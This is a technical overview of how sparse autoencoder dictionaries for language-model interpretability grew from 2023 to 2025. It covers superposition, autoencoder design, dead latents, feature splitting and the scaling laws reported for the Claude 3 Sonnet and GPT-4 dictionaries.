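# Growth in the size of sparse autoencoders trained for interpretability, 2023–2025

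## What dictionary size measures, and the first dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, the subject model, to break that activity into simpler parts. The subject model is usually a language model, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of its layers turns every token into a vector of numbers, called activations. Single entries of that vector are hard to interpret. The SAE rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, and many of these directions have a recognizable meaning, such as text in Arabic script or strings of DNA letters. The list is the SAE's dictionary, each entry is a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary size, n. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its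 internal parts.

The largest dictionary that the AI company Anthropic trained for *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) had 131,072 latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) reported one with 33,554,432, 256 times as many. The benefit of this growth depends on why a dictionary should be large and on how many of its latents are used.

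### Superposition

Vectors of D numbers can point in at most D mutually perpendicular directions. If a network gave every concept its own perpendicular direction, a dictionary of D latents would be enough to cover them all, and in the simplest case each neuron would stand for one concept. Real neurons rarely stand for just one. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

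The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested directly. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features (concepts with a direction of their own) than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. When one feature is active, the others therefore look slightly active too, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two overlapping features seldom occur together and interference does little harm.

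The test used synthetic data so the true features were known. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx and was trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, the network stored additional ones, in directions that were not all at right angles. Runs with 20 features in five dimensions showed the same change. Without the ReLU, the network kept only as many features as it had dimensions at every level of sparsity.

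The case of two features sharing one dimension shows why the ReLU matters. Suppose feature a points up and feature b points down, so that h = a − b. Then ReLU(h) recovers a and ReLU(−h) recovers b exactly, unless both are active at once. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that as the two features grow rarer, the share of their variance that this kind of decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero, while every linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained. They also review results showing that if one linear map has to recover the features whichever of them are active, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number active at once. For sparse optimization, a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough.

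The width of a layer gives no target for n, because how many features fit depends on how many are active at once and on how the network reads them. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to count, either. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks to real ones.

### How the autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to recover the features from the activations alone. The version that Bricken and colleagues used processes an activation vector x of dimension D as follows.

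1. It subtracts a learned offset b from x.
2. The encoder, a matrix E with n rows, multiplies the result, adds a second offset c and applies the ReLU: f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c). The n numbers in f are the activations of the latents, and most of them should be zero.
3. The decoder, a matrix W with n columns, rebuilds the vector: x̂ = Wf + b. Column i of W is the direction of latent i.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimize a loss with two terms, averaged over many activation vectors:

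loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 sparsity penalty with strength λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of latents on every token and still reconstruct x well. The columns of W have length one because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every f and lengthening the columns to compensate.

The penalty also makes latents systematically undershoot the values they should reproduce. If one latent has to reproduce the number 2, with λ = 1, the loss is (2 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1.5. This undershooting is one reason for later designs such as TopK, which drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents directly.

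### Measures of size

The dictionary size n is the total number of latents, whatever they do. Dividing n by D gives the expansion factor, which allows comparison between subject models of different widths. For example, 4,096 latents on 512-dimensional activations give an expansion factor of 8. Sparsity, written L0, is the average number of latents active on one token. It is written k in designs that fix this number in advance. A dictionary with millions of latents may have an L0 below 300, meaning that, on average, fewer than 300 of them are used to describe a token.

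Some latents never activate. Templeton and colleagues count a latent as dead if it is inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, and live otherwise. Dead latents take up as much storage as live ones but explain nothing, so the live count is a fairer measure of a dictionary. Even the live count can overstate how much a dictionary captures. When the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated *Towards Monosemanticity* on another one-layer model, he found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction.

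Normalized error measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. It is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², summed over a sample, divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation vector. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the average. Some papers instead report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the normalized error, so a normalized error of 0.35 means 65% of the variance is explained.

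### What size costs

The encoder and decoder each have D × n weights, so an SAE has about 2 × D × n parameters. The offsets add only n + D more. For D = 512 and n = 131,072, the weights total 2 × 512 × 131,072 = 134,217,728, or about 134 million.

Training compute also depends on D × n. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 4 × D × n operations. The backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights, takes roughly twice as many. Dense training, which computes every latent whether or not it is active, therefore takes about 12 × D × n operations per token. In the example, this is about 805 million operations per token, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ over 8 billion tokens.

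For a fixed D, training compute grows with n times the number of tokens. If a larger dictionary also needs more tokens because the features it adds are rarer, compute grows faster than n.

### The first experiments

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the method in late 2022 in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from Conjecture, a company then working on AI safety. They began with synthetic data built from 512 known feature directions in a 256-dimensional space, with an average of five active at a time. An SAE trained on this data recovered the true directions almost completely, which surprised them a little, since a low reconstruction error does not guarantee it. Recovery remained good for dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true number of features, provided the sparsity penalty was strong enough. Dead latents almost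 never appeared until the dictionary was larger than the true set, so they looked like a usable sign that a dictionary was big enough.

This sign failed on a real model, a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. The team trained SAEs on activations of dimension 1,024 from its MLP layers (the sublayers that process each token separately) and saw no dead latents even with 102,400 latents. They inferred, with heavy qualification, that the model might hold more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure, because many readers had made too much of it, and strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained. He also regretted dividing the sparsity penalty by the number of latents, which weakened the penalty on each latent as the dictionary grew. *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of follow-up slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge on work from early 2023, moved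 to a much smaller language model and listed a random sample of latents. Some had clear meanings, such as Greek letters or the full stop after "Mr" and "Dr". Others mixed unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im".

Sharkey then supervised a more thorough study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). It focused mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, in two small open models, Pythia-70M (D = 512) and Pythia-410M (D = 1,024). Expansion factors ranged from 0.5 to 8, or 256 to 4,096 latents on the smaller model. The autoencoders used the transposed encoder matrix as the decoder, which halved the parameter count. A training run on 5 to 50 million activation vectors took under an hour on one GPU.

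GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from sample texts, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activations on other texts. The latent's interpretability score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. The SAE's latents scored well above neurons, random directions and the directions found by standard statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the language model's activations more accurately than smaller ones, with similar average interpretability scores.

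The reconstructions were still poor. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Many latents also died in dictionaries trained on MLP layers. A dictionary twice as large as the layer could have fewer than half its latents active enough to score, leaving fewer usable latents than the layer had neurons.

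### *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues chose the simplest language model they could not already explain, a transformer with one attention block and one MLP block of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. A model this small probably has fewer features to find, and a latent's effect on its predictions is nearly linear, so the effect is easy to check. They trained SAEs on the MLP activations, with 512 latents (an expansion factor of 1) to 131,072 (a factor of 256). By the formula above, the largest SAE had about a thousand times as many weights as the MLP block.

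| Study | Activations | D | Dictionary size | Training activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | MLP, six-layer model | 1,024 | up to 102,400 | about 15 million |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Residual stream, Pythia-70M | 512 | 256 to 4,096 | 5 to 50 million |
| Bricken and colleagues | MLP, one-layer model | 512 | 512 to 131,072 | about 8 billion |

The Conjecture dictionaries were nominally almost as large as Anthropic's, but they were trained on roughly 150 activation vectors per latent, compared with more than 60,000 for Anthropic's. Bricken and colleagues reported that more data made latents subjectively sharper. They also revived dead latents during training by resetting them to point at inputs the SAE was reconstructing badly.

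Most of their analysis concerned a run with 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never activated over 100 million tokens and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million, which left 3,636 for study. One author rated a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which were which, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Automated scoring by Anthropic's model Claude also favoured the latents, but a control experiment gives reason for caution about these scores. An SAE trained on a version of the model with shuffled weights got an even higher median score, because many of its latents responded to a single token, which is easy to describe and predict.

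The 4,096-latent SAE recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, meaning that replacing the real activations with the SAE's output harmed the predictions 21% as much as deleting the layer would. A run with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. The authors presented that run as an extreme example of using more latents or a weaker sparsity penalty, so dictionary size may not account for the whole gain. They also expected each further step towards 100% to take more latents than the last.

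### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries also divided some features among more latents. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent was active on all base64 text, which is data encoded as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three latents for base64, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 latents, one responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text, which the researchers discovered by decoding the strings. The tokenizer normally merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is almost never followed by another digit, and the digit latent accordingly gives digits much less support as a continuation. The finer dictionary had thus found a distinction that the model uses, but it is less clear whether this holds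 for all splits. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents responding mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, and the researchers considered the possibility that the sparsity penalty itself encourages such narrow latents.

Anthropic's researchers conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary returns one broad latent per cluster. If so, a small dictionary is a fair summary of a large one, and the exact number of latents matters little. They described this number as a "knob" for the resolution at which one sees the model. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) later found in *A is for Absorption* that the splitting of a general feature into more specific ones is not robust, which makes dictionary size look less reliable as a control on resolution. In Anthropic's original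 data, latents merged as well as split from one size to the next, so the dictionaries do not form a neat tree. Anthropic's researchers also acknowledged that some features may be continuous families with no finite number of members, in which case splitting could continue indefinitely.

As n grew, the dictionaries split existing features and also gained latents for rarer ones. Even at 131,072 latents, the authors saw no sign of having exhausted the features of a model with 512 neurons. A bigger dictionary may contain concepts that the smaller one missed, or finer divisions of concepts it already had, and n does not distinguish between them.

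### The open question of scale

All of this work concerned a model far smaller than any in commercial use. Bricken and colleagues listed scaling to frontier models among the most important questions ahead, and illustrated the difficulty with an SAE with an expansion factor of 100, trained on a single MLP layer of width 10,000. It would have a million latents and about 20 billion parameters. Many features would be so rare that training it might require a substantial fraction of the text used to train the subject model. Bricken and colleagues thought it plausible that the SAE would cost more to train than the subject model.

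The researchers did not know how the best expansion factor changes as the subject model grows, or how much more data a larger dictionary needs. They wanted to answer both questions with scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict the result from size and compute. They remained optimistic, partly because the obstacle now looked like an engineering problem of a kind large AI companies are used to solving. But nobody had yet shown that the method would work on a large model at an affordable price.

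## The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries of May 2024

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's interpretability team showed that the method works on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then the middle-sized model in the company's commercial range. The paper appeared on Anthropic's website on 21 May 2024 and on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. Templeton and colleagues found latents for famous people, countries, errors in computer code and much else. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its highest normal activation, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

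The dictionaries covered only part of what Sonnet knows, however, and the team's own figures suggest that covering the rest would be extremely expensive.

### Three sizes

The team trained dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, which it called 1M, 4M and 34M. All three took their input from the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer, where the researchers expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so each latent takes less compute to train. The researchers also suspected that large models spread some features over several layers. The residual stream should combine at least some of those pieces, because every earlier layer has added to it.

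In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Sonnet seems to have been much harder to reconstruct than the small models used in earlier work. *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of informal research notes from the same Anthropic team, describes an SAE trained on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. That SAE used the same sparsity coefficient and had 131,072 latents, an eighth as many as the smallest Sonnet dictionary. It explained about 84% of the variance with only 33 latents active on an average token.

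Anthropic has not disclosed Sonnet's dimensions, so nobody outside the company can calculate the expansion factors. Commentators have guessed the width of the residual stream by analogy with other models. If it were the same as in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which has 12,288 dimensions, the three factors would be about 85, 341 and 2,731. Other guesses put the width near 8,000, or at no more than 30,000, so the largest dictionary's factor might be between about 1,100 and 4,100. Even the low end is more than four times the largest factor in *Towards Monosemanticity*. At a width of 8,192, the largest SAE would have about 550 billion weights, more than many language models.

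### Scaling laws as a design tool

A training run of this size is too expensive for trial and error, so the team chose the settings by fitting scaling laws to smaller runs and extrapolating. It had worked out this procedure in the April notes, using the residual stream after the third layer of the four-layer transformer.

Each training step uses a fixed amount of new data, so the compute C is proportional to n × T, where T is the number of steps. The researchers trained SAEs with many combinations of n and T, holding the other settings fixed, and recorded the lowest loss at each level of compute. The loss was the reconstruction error plus five times the L1 penalty.

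On Sonnet, the lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law in compute over the range tested, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about the same percentage. The best number of latents, n, and the best number of training steps, T, also followed power laws in compute, C, with n ∝ Cᵃ and T ∝ Cᵇ. Because C is proportional to n × T, the exponents must add up to 1, and Templeton and colleagues found that a was somewhat larger than b. If, for illustration, a were 0.6 and b were 0.4, a hundredfold increase in compute would be best spent on about 16 times as many latents and about 6 times as many steps. They warned that the trend might change at larger budgets.

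The team used these fits to choose the number of steps for the 34M run. The best learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, also fell roughly as a power law in compute. They extrapolated that trend too, then tried a narrow range of values around the prediction.

All of this optimizes the training loss, which matters only if a lower loss means a more useful dictionary. Templeton and colleagues had found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they called the loss a proxy and had little confidence that it was the best one. The April notes report that, in some cases, halving the number of latents and training for twice as long, which uses the same compute, reduced the number of active latents by 30% but changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%. Two dictionaries can therefore have nearly the same loss even though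 one gives a noticeably simpler description of each token. The notes also warn that the link between loss and usefulness might not hold at sufficient scale.

The team tested the link in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2024). In one test, Claude saw sample texts for a latent and had to predict which of two new prompts would activate it. In another, it had to match a text to one of two latents. Scores on three such measures improved roughly in line with the loss as the team varied the number of latents and the amount of training. But the team had chosen those three measures from a larger set because they tracked the loss, so the agreement is weak evidence. The standard SAE in these experiments also had only about 260,000 latents, far fewer than the dictionaries the team had raised the concern about in the April notes.

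### Live latents

Much of the growth in size went into dead latents, whose share rose steeply from one dictionary to the next.

| Dictionary | Total latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Of the 29 million latents added between the 4M and 34M dictionaries, about 9 million were live, and the other 20 million took as much compute per latent to train.

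Some of the 22 million dead latents may have been useful. A latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would probably not activate in the test sample of 10 million tokens, so it would count as dead. The cutoff matters little for a small dictionary of common concepts, but a dictionary of this size is supposed to include rare ones too.

The problem seems to have surprised the team. In April it had reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and that it had reached single-digit millions of latents without trouble. It had also stopped reviving dead latents during training. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number, and such methods soon followed. In June, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) presented a recipe for training very wide dictionaries with very few dead latents. Anthropic's *Circuits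 Updates* (January 2025) described a small penalty that pushes inactive latents back towards use, and a new initialization that makes about 10,000 latents active on each input at the start of training. The high share of dead latents was therefore largely due to the recipe used for these dictionaries, and a dictionary of 34 million latents trained today could have many more live ones.

### Which concepts get a latent

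To measure coverage, the researchers chose a concept that Sonnet knows and looked for a latent devoted to it. They gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and selected the five latents that were most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent from sample texts, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, but one that mentioned such physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would just pass.

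Sonnet could list every London borough when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in its largest dictionary, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The search could have missed active latents outside the top five, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers tested this on 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and estimated frequency by counting how often the name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. This overcounts a few concepts whose names have other meanings, such as the element lead. In every category, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which latents began to appear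 was similar across categories.

A concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or roughly once in a million tokens for the 1M dictionary and once in 12 million for the 34M one. Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of live latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

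*Scaling Monosemanticity* suggested a connection with Zipf's law, the observation that the nth most common item in a collection is often about 1/n as common as the first. If a dictionary of N live latents covers the N most common concepts, the rarest one it includes has a frequency proportional to 1/N, as observed. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gave a mathematical reason why SAEs should cover the most common concepts first. In its simplest model, every feature is either present or absent, and one latent is enough to capture it. A latent assigned to a feature then reduces the average loss in proportion to how often the feature occurs, so the best use of N latents is to cover the N most frequent features.

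Under the same model, the pattern may not be benign. If some features are manifolds (continuous families, such as the points of a circle), an SAE can keep reducing its loss by covering a common manifold with more and more narrow latents, which leaves fewer latents for rare features. Suppose that the frequency of the ith most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold given m latents falls as m^−β. If β is smaller than α, the fraction of latents that discover new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation with a single manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

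Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. When they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, extra latents soon stopped helping. The Sonnet result does not settle the question either, because when latents pile up in their model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as N^−(1+β), which for a small β is close to the 1/N pattern that Templeton and colleagues observed.

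### Finer latents and new ones

The Sonnet dictionaries also showed the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues had seen in the one-layer model. One latent for San Francisco in the 1M dictionary corresponded to two latents in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary. The researchers matched the latents by the similarity of their directions and meanings.

Other latents covered new subjects. Near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, and the researchers found nothing related among the nearest latents of the 1M dictionary. They did not report what shares of the 11 million additional live latents came from splitting and from new subjects. The frequency rule does not separate the two, because a latent for one neighbourhood of San Francisco counts both as a rare concept gaining a latent and as a split of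 the city's latent.

An SAE can represent a concept without having a dedicated latent for it. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Such combinations may have represented some of the London boroughs that lacked their own latents. The reconstruction would still contain the information, but a researcher looking for a single latent to monitor or adjust would not find one.

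### The cost of completeness

The frequency rule also suggests that a larger dictionary needs more data. If an SAE must encounter a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, a concept half as frequent takes twice as much text to learn. Templeton and colleagues concluded that training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of features learned. Under their scaling law, however, the best number of latents grew faster than the number of training steps, so each latent received less data as the compute budget rose. The allocation of compute that gives the lowest loss may therefore not be the one that finds the largest number of rare concepts.

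If training data grows in proportion to dictionary size, compute grows with the square of the number of latents. A dictionary with a billion live latents would have about 85 times as many as the 34M dictionary. If the share of dead latents stayed the same, training it would take 85 times as many total latents and 85 times as much data, or roughly 7,300 times the compute, for one layer of one model.

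Anthropic's researchers did not know how many features Sonnet has, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the language model had. They considered this untenable and called for far more efficient algorithms. One idea was to divide the SAE into specialized parts and run only some of them on each token. Another was to learn rare features from less data by using information about how activations affect the model's output.

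In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research, tried to estimate how many features were still missing. He put the number resolved so far at 13 million, a little above the figure in the paper. Some of these represented San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He reasoned that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so the model should have at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. He compared the rarest features to dark matter because they might make up most of a model's features but be impossible to extract without a major breakthrough in efficiency. The estimate assumes that Claude has a separate feature for each of these places. If it represents them by combining more general features, as in the New York example,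 the true number could be much lower.

Researchers interested in one subject can add text about it to the SAE's training data, which takes less compute than training a larger dictionary. The 34M dictionary had few latents specific to biological weapons, and in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2024) Bricken and three colleagues described adding synthetic text on the subject. The most important latent for predicting harmful biological prompts was then one about modifying pathogens, where previously it had been one about resources for making dangerous or illegal items in general. Templeton and colleagues had been unable to say whether the frequency rule reflected Sonnet's training data or the SAE's, because the two were so similar. This experiment changed only the SAE's data, so at least part of the effect must come from that data. Bricken and colleagues described individual latents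 but did not report how many the extra text had produced.

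## The GPT-4 dictionary of June 2024 and its scaling laws

On 6 June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic published the Sonnet dictionaries, OpenAI released a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. The accompanying paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by Leo Gao, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues, presents scaling laws that cover dictionary size, sparsity and the size of the subject model.

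The team trained the dictionary on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4's layers. They wanted a layer late enough that it should contain many features, but not yet specialized in predicting the next token. The dictionary probably has exactly 2²⁴ latents, or about 16.8 million, since the paper's other sizes are powers of two. That gives about 2,400 training tokens per latent, compared with more than 60,000 for the largest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Many of the smaller experiments used GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

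### A fixed number of active latents

In place of the L1 penalty, Gao and colleagues used TopK, a rule that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. In the notation used earlier:

f = TopK(E(x − b)), x̂ = Wf + b, loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Dropping the penalty should also end the undershooting it causes. To check this, the team froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then adjusted only the latents' values to minimize reconstruction error. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs, so undershooting does not explain all of TopK's advantage.

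TopK also makes it easier to compare dictionaries of different sizes. With an L1 penalty, researchers have to tune λ and see what sparsity results, whereas TopK lets them set the same k for a small dictionary and a large one. At equal sparsity, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU ones, and the advantage grew with dictionary size. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, regardless of how much there is to describe. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes this as probably suboptimal.

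### Keeping latents alive

Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. Two changes to training reduced the share to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary.

The team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent at first responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. The two directions can diverge during training.

The other is an extra term in the loss, called AuxK. On each token the SAE leaves an error e = x − x̂. Among the latents that have not activated for 10 million tokens, AuxK selects those with the highest encoder values, typically 512, and uses them to build a reconstruction ê of the error. Training then adds ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, with a weight of about 1/32. This trains dead latents to capture what the live ones miss, and increases compute by about 10%.

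With 7% of its latents dead, the GPT-4 dictionary has about 15.6 million live ones. That is about a third more than the largest Sonnet dictionary, which is nominally twice the size but has only about 11.7 million live latents. Both teams used the same cutoff of 10 million tokens, but AuxK acts on latents at exactly that cutoff, which may inflate OpenAI's live count. Live latents are also not necessarily meaningful. Gao and colleagues reported that many latents, especially in GPT-4, activated on texts with no single clear theme.

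### Four scaling laws

The paper fits or describes four relationships between size and normalized error. They differ in what varies and what stays fixed.

| Relationship | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Error and compute | Compute budget, with the best dictionary size for each | k, subject model |
| Error at convergence and size | n | k, subject model |
| Joint law | n and k | Subject model; training runs to convergence |
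| Subject model size | Subject model and n | k = 32 |

For compute, the fitted curve on GPT-4 is

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. A tenfold increase in C lowers the part of the error above 0.09 by about 18%. Anthropic had fitted a similar law on Sonnet, but to a loss that combined error with the sparsity penalty.

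Gao and colleagues nevertheless called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. Seeking the lowest loss for a given budget makes sense for a language model because people train it for its predictions. People train an SAE for its latents, and reconstruction is only a means of getting them. Comparing errors across dictionary sizes is also unfair, because a larger dictionary can describe a token more precisely whether or not its latents mean anything. With k = 32, the choice of active latents can carry at most about 360 bits in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, and about 650 bits in one of 16.8 million. An infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could give every activation vector its own latent and so reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

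The team therefore also trained SAEs to convergence, the point at which further training barely reduces the error. This shows the best reconstruction the method can reach at a given n, regardless of compute. In practice, the team would choose a training length between the compute-optimal one and convergence. Training to convergence removes the effect of the compute budget from the comparison, but the larger dictionary still has the advantage of more bits.

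"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" examined the effect of subject model size using a series of models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The smallest had roughly a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Larger models may also have more features active at once, which a fixed k does not allow for.

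### Working through the joint law

For GPT-4, the joint law, with natural logarithms, is

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain n, so it is the irreducible loss. Setting k = 32 gives

error ≈ 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20

At 32,768 latents the first term is about 0.28 and the total about 0.47. At 16.8 million latents, 512 times as many, the first term is about 0.10 and the total 0.30. Halving the first term takes 2^(1/0.163), or about 70 times as many latents. The same calculation for other values of k shows how the return on size depends on sparsity:

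| k | Error at 32,768 latents | Error at 16.8 million | Irreducible loss | Growth in n that halves the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 71 times |
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 37 times |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 23 times |

Adding latents reduces reconstruction error faster when k, the number of latents that can be active at once, is larger. The scaling law applies only while k is small compared with the width of the residual stream, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that width.

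The figures for 16.8 million latents are extrapolated from a fit to dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents. The team lacked the compute to train the 16.8-million-latent dictionary to convergence, so it could not include it in the fit. The coefficients also describe only one layer of one model. Later work on open models fitted laws of this form layer by layer.

The irreducible loss surprised the authors, because an arbitrarily large autoencoder can in principle reconstruct its input perfectly. They kept the term because the curves fitted much worse without it. They tentatively suggest that activations contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can capture only very slowly as it grows. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. At an exponent of −0.04, halving the error would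 take about 34 million times as many latents, so the error would look constant over any practical range. If this explanation is right, the 0.20 at k = 32 is a practical limit rather than a theoretical one.

Larger dictionaries also need more data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so 512 times as many latents need about 58 times as many tokens and about 30,000 times as much compute. The team cut compute by up to a factor of six by skipping inactive latents in every step except the encoder's forward pass, which still has to cover all n latents.

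The number of training tokens grows more slowly than the number of latents, n. Each token trains only the k latents active on it and any dead latents that AuxK selects, so if n grows 512-fold and the number of tokens 58-fold, the average latent gets about a ninth as much training signal. Extended far enough, this trend would leave each latent with almost no signal, and "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" concludes that it must break at some point. Templeton and colleagues had likewise argued that data must eventually grow in proportion to the number of features learned.

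### Tests of quality

In earlier papers, researchers had judged reconstructions by how much better they were than deleting the activations. The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2% by that measure. But deleting the whole residual stream ruins a language model, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much pretraining compute would produce a model with the same language-modelling loss. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

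The team also tested the latents themselves, mostly on GPT-2 small:

- For 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text, it looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. Larger dictionaries generally contained better ones. The authors considered this test noisy and dependent on assumptions about which features are natural.
- An automated method described each latent by short token patterns with wildcards. The descriptions were generally most accurate for dictionaries with many latents and a small k. The method captures only simple patterns, however. When the team ran GPT-2 small on latent values predicted from the descriptions, most of what the SAE had reconstructed remained unexplained.
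- Deleting one latent at a time showed how widely its effects spread. The effects were concentrated on the equivalent of 10–14% of the model's output values, compared with 60% for a single channel of the residual stream. Larger dictionaries generally had latents with more concentrated effects.

These trends did not hold at k = 512, which is close to the residual stream's 768 dimensions. At that value of k, many latents were active on a large share of tokens.

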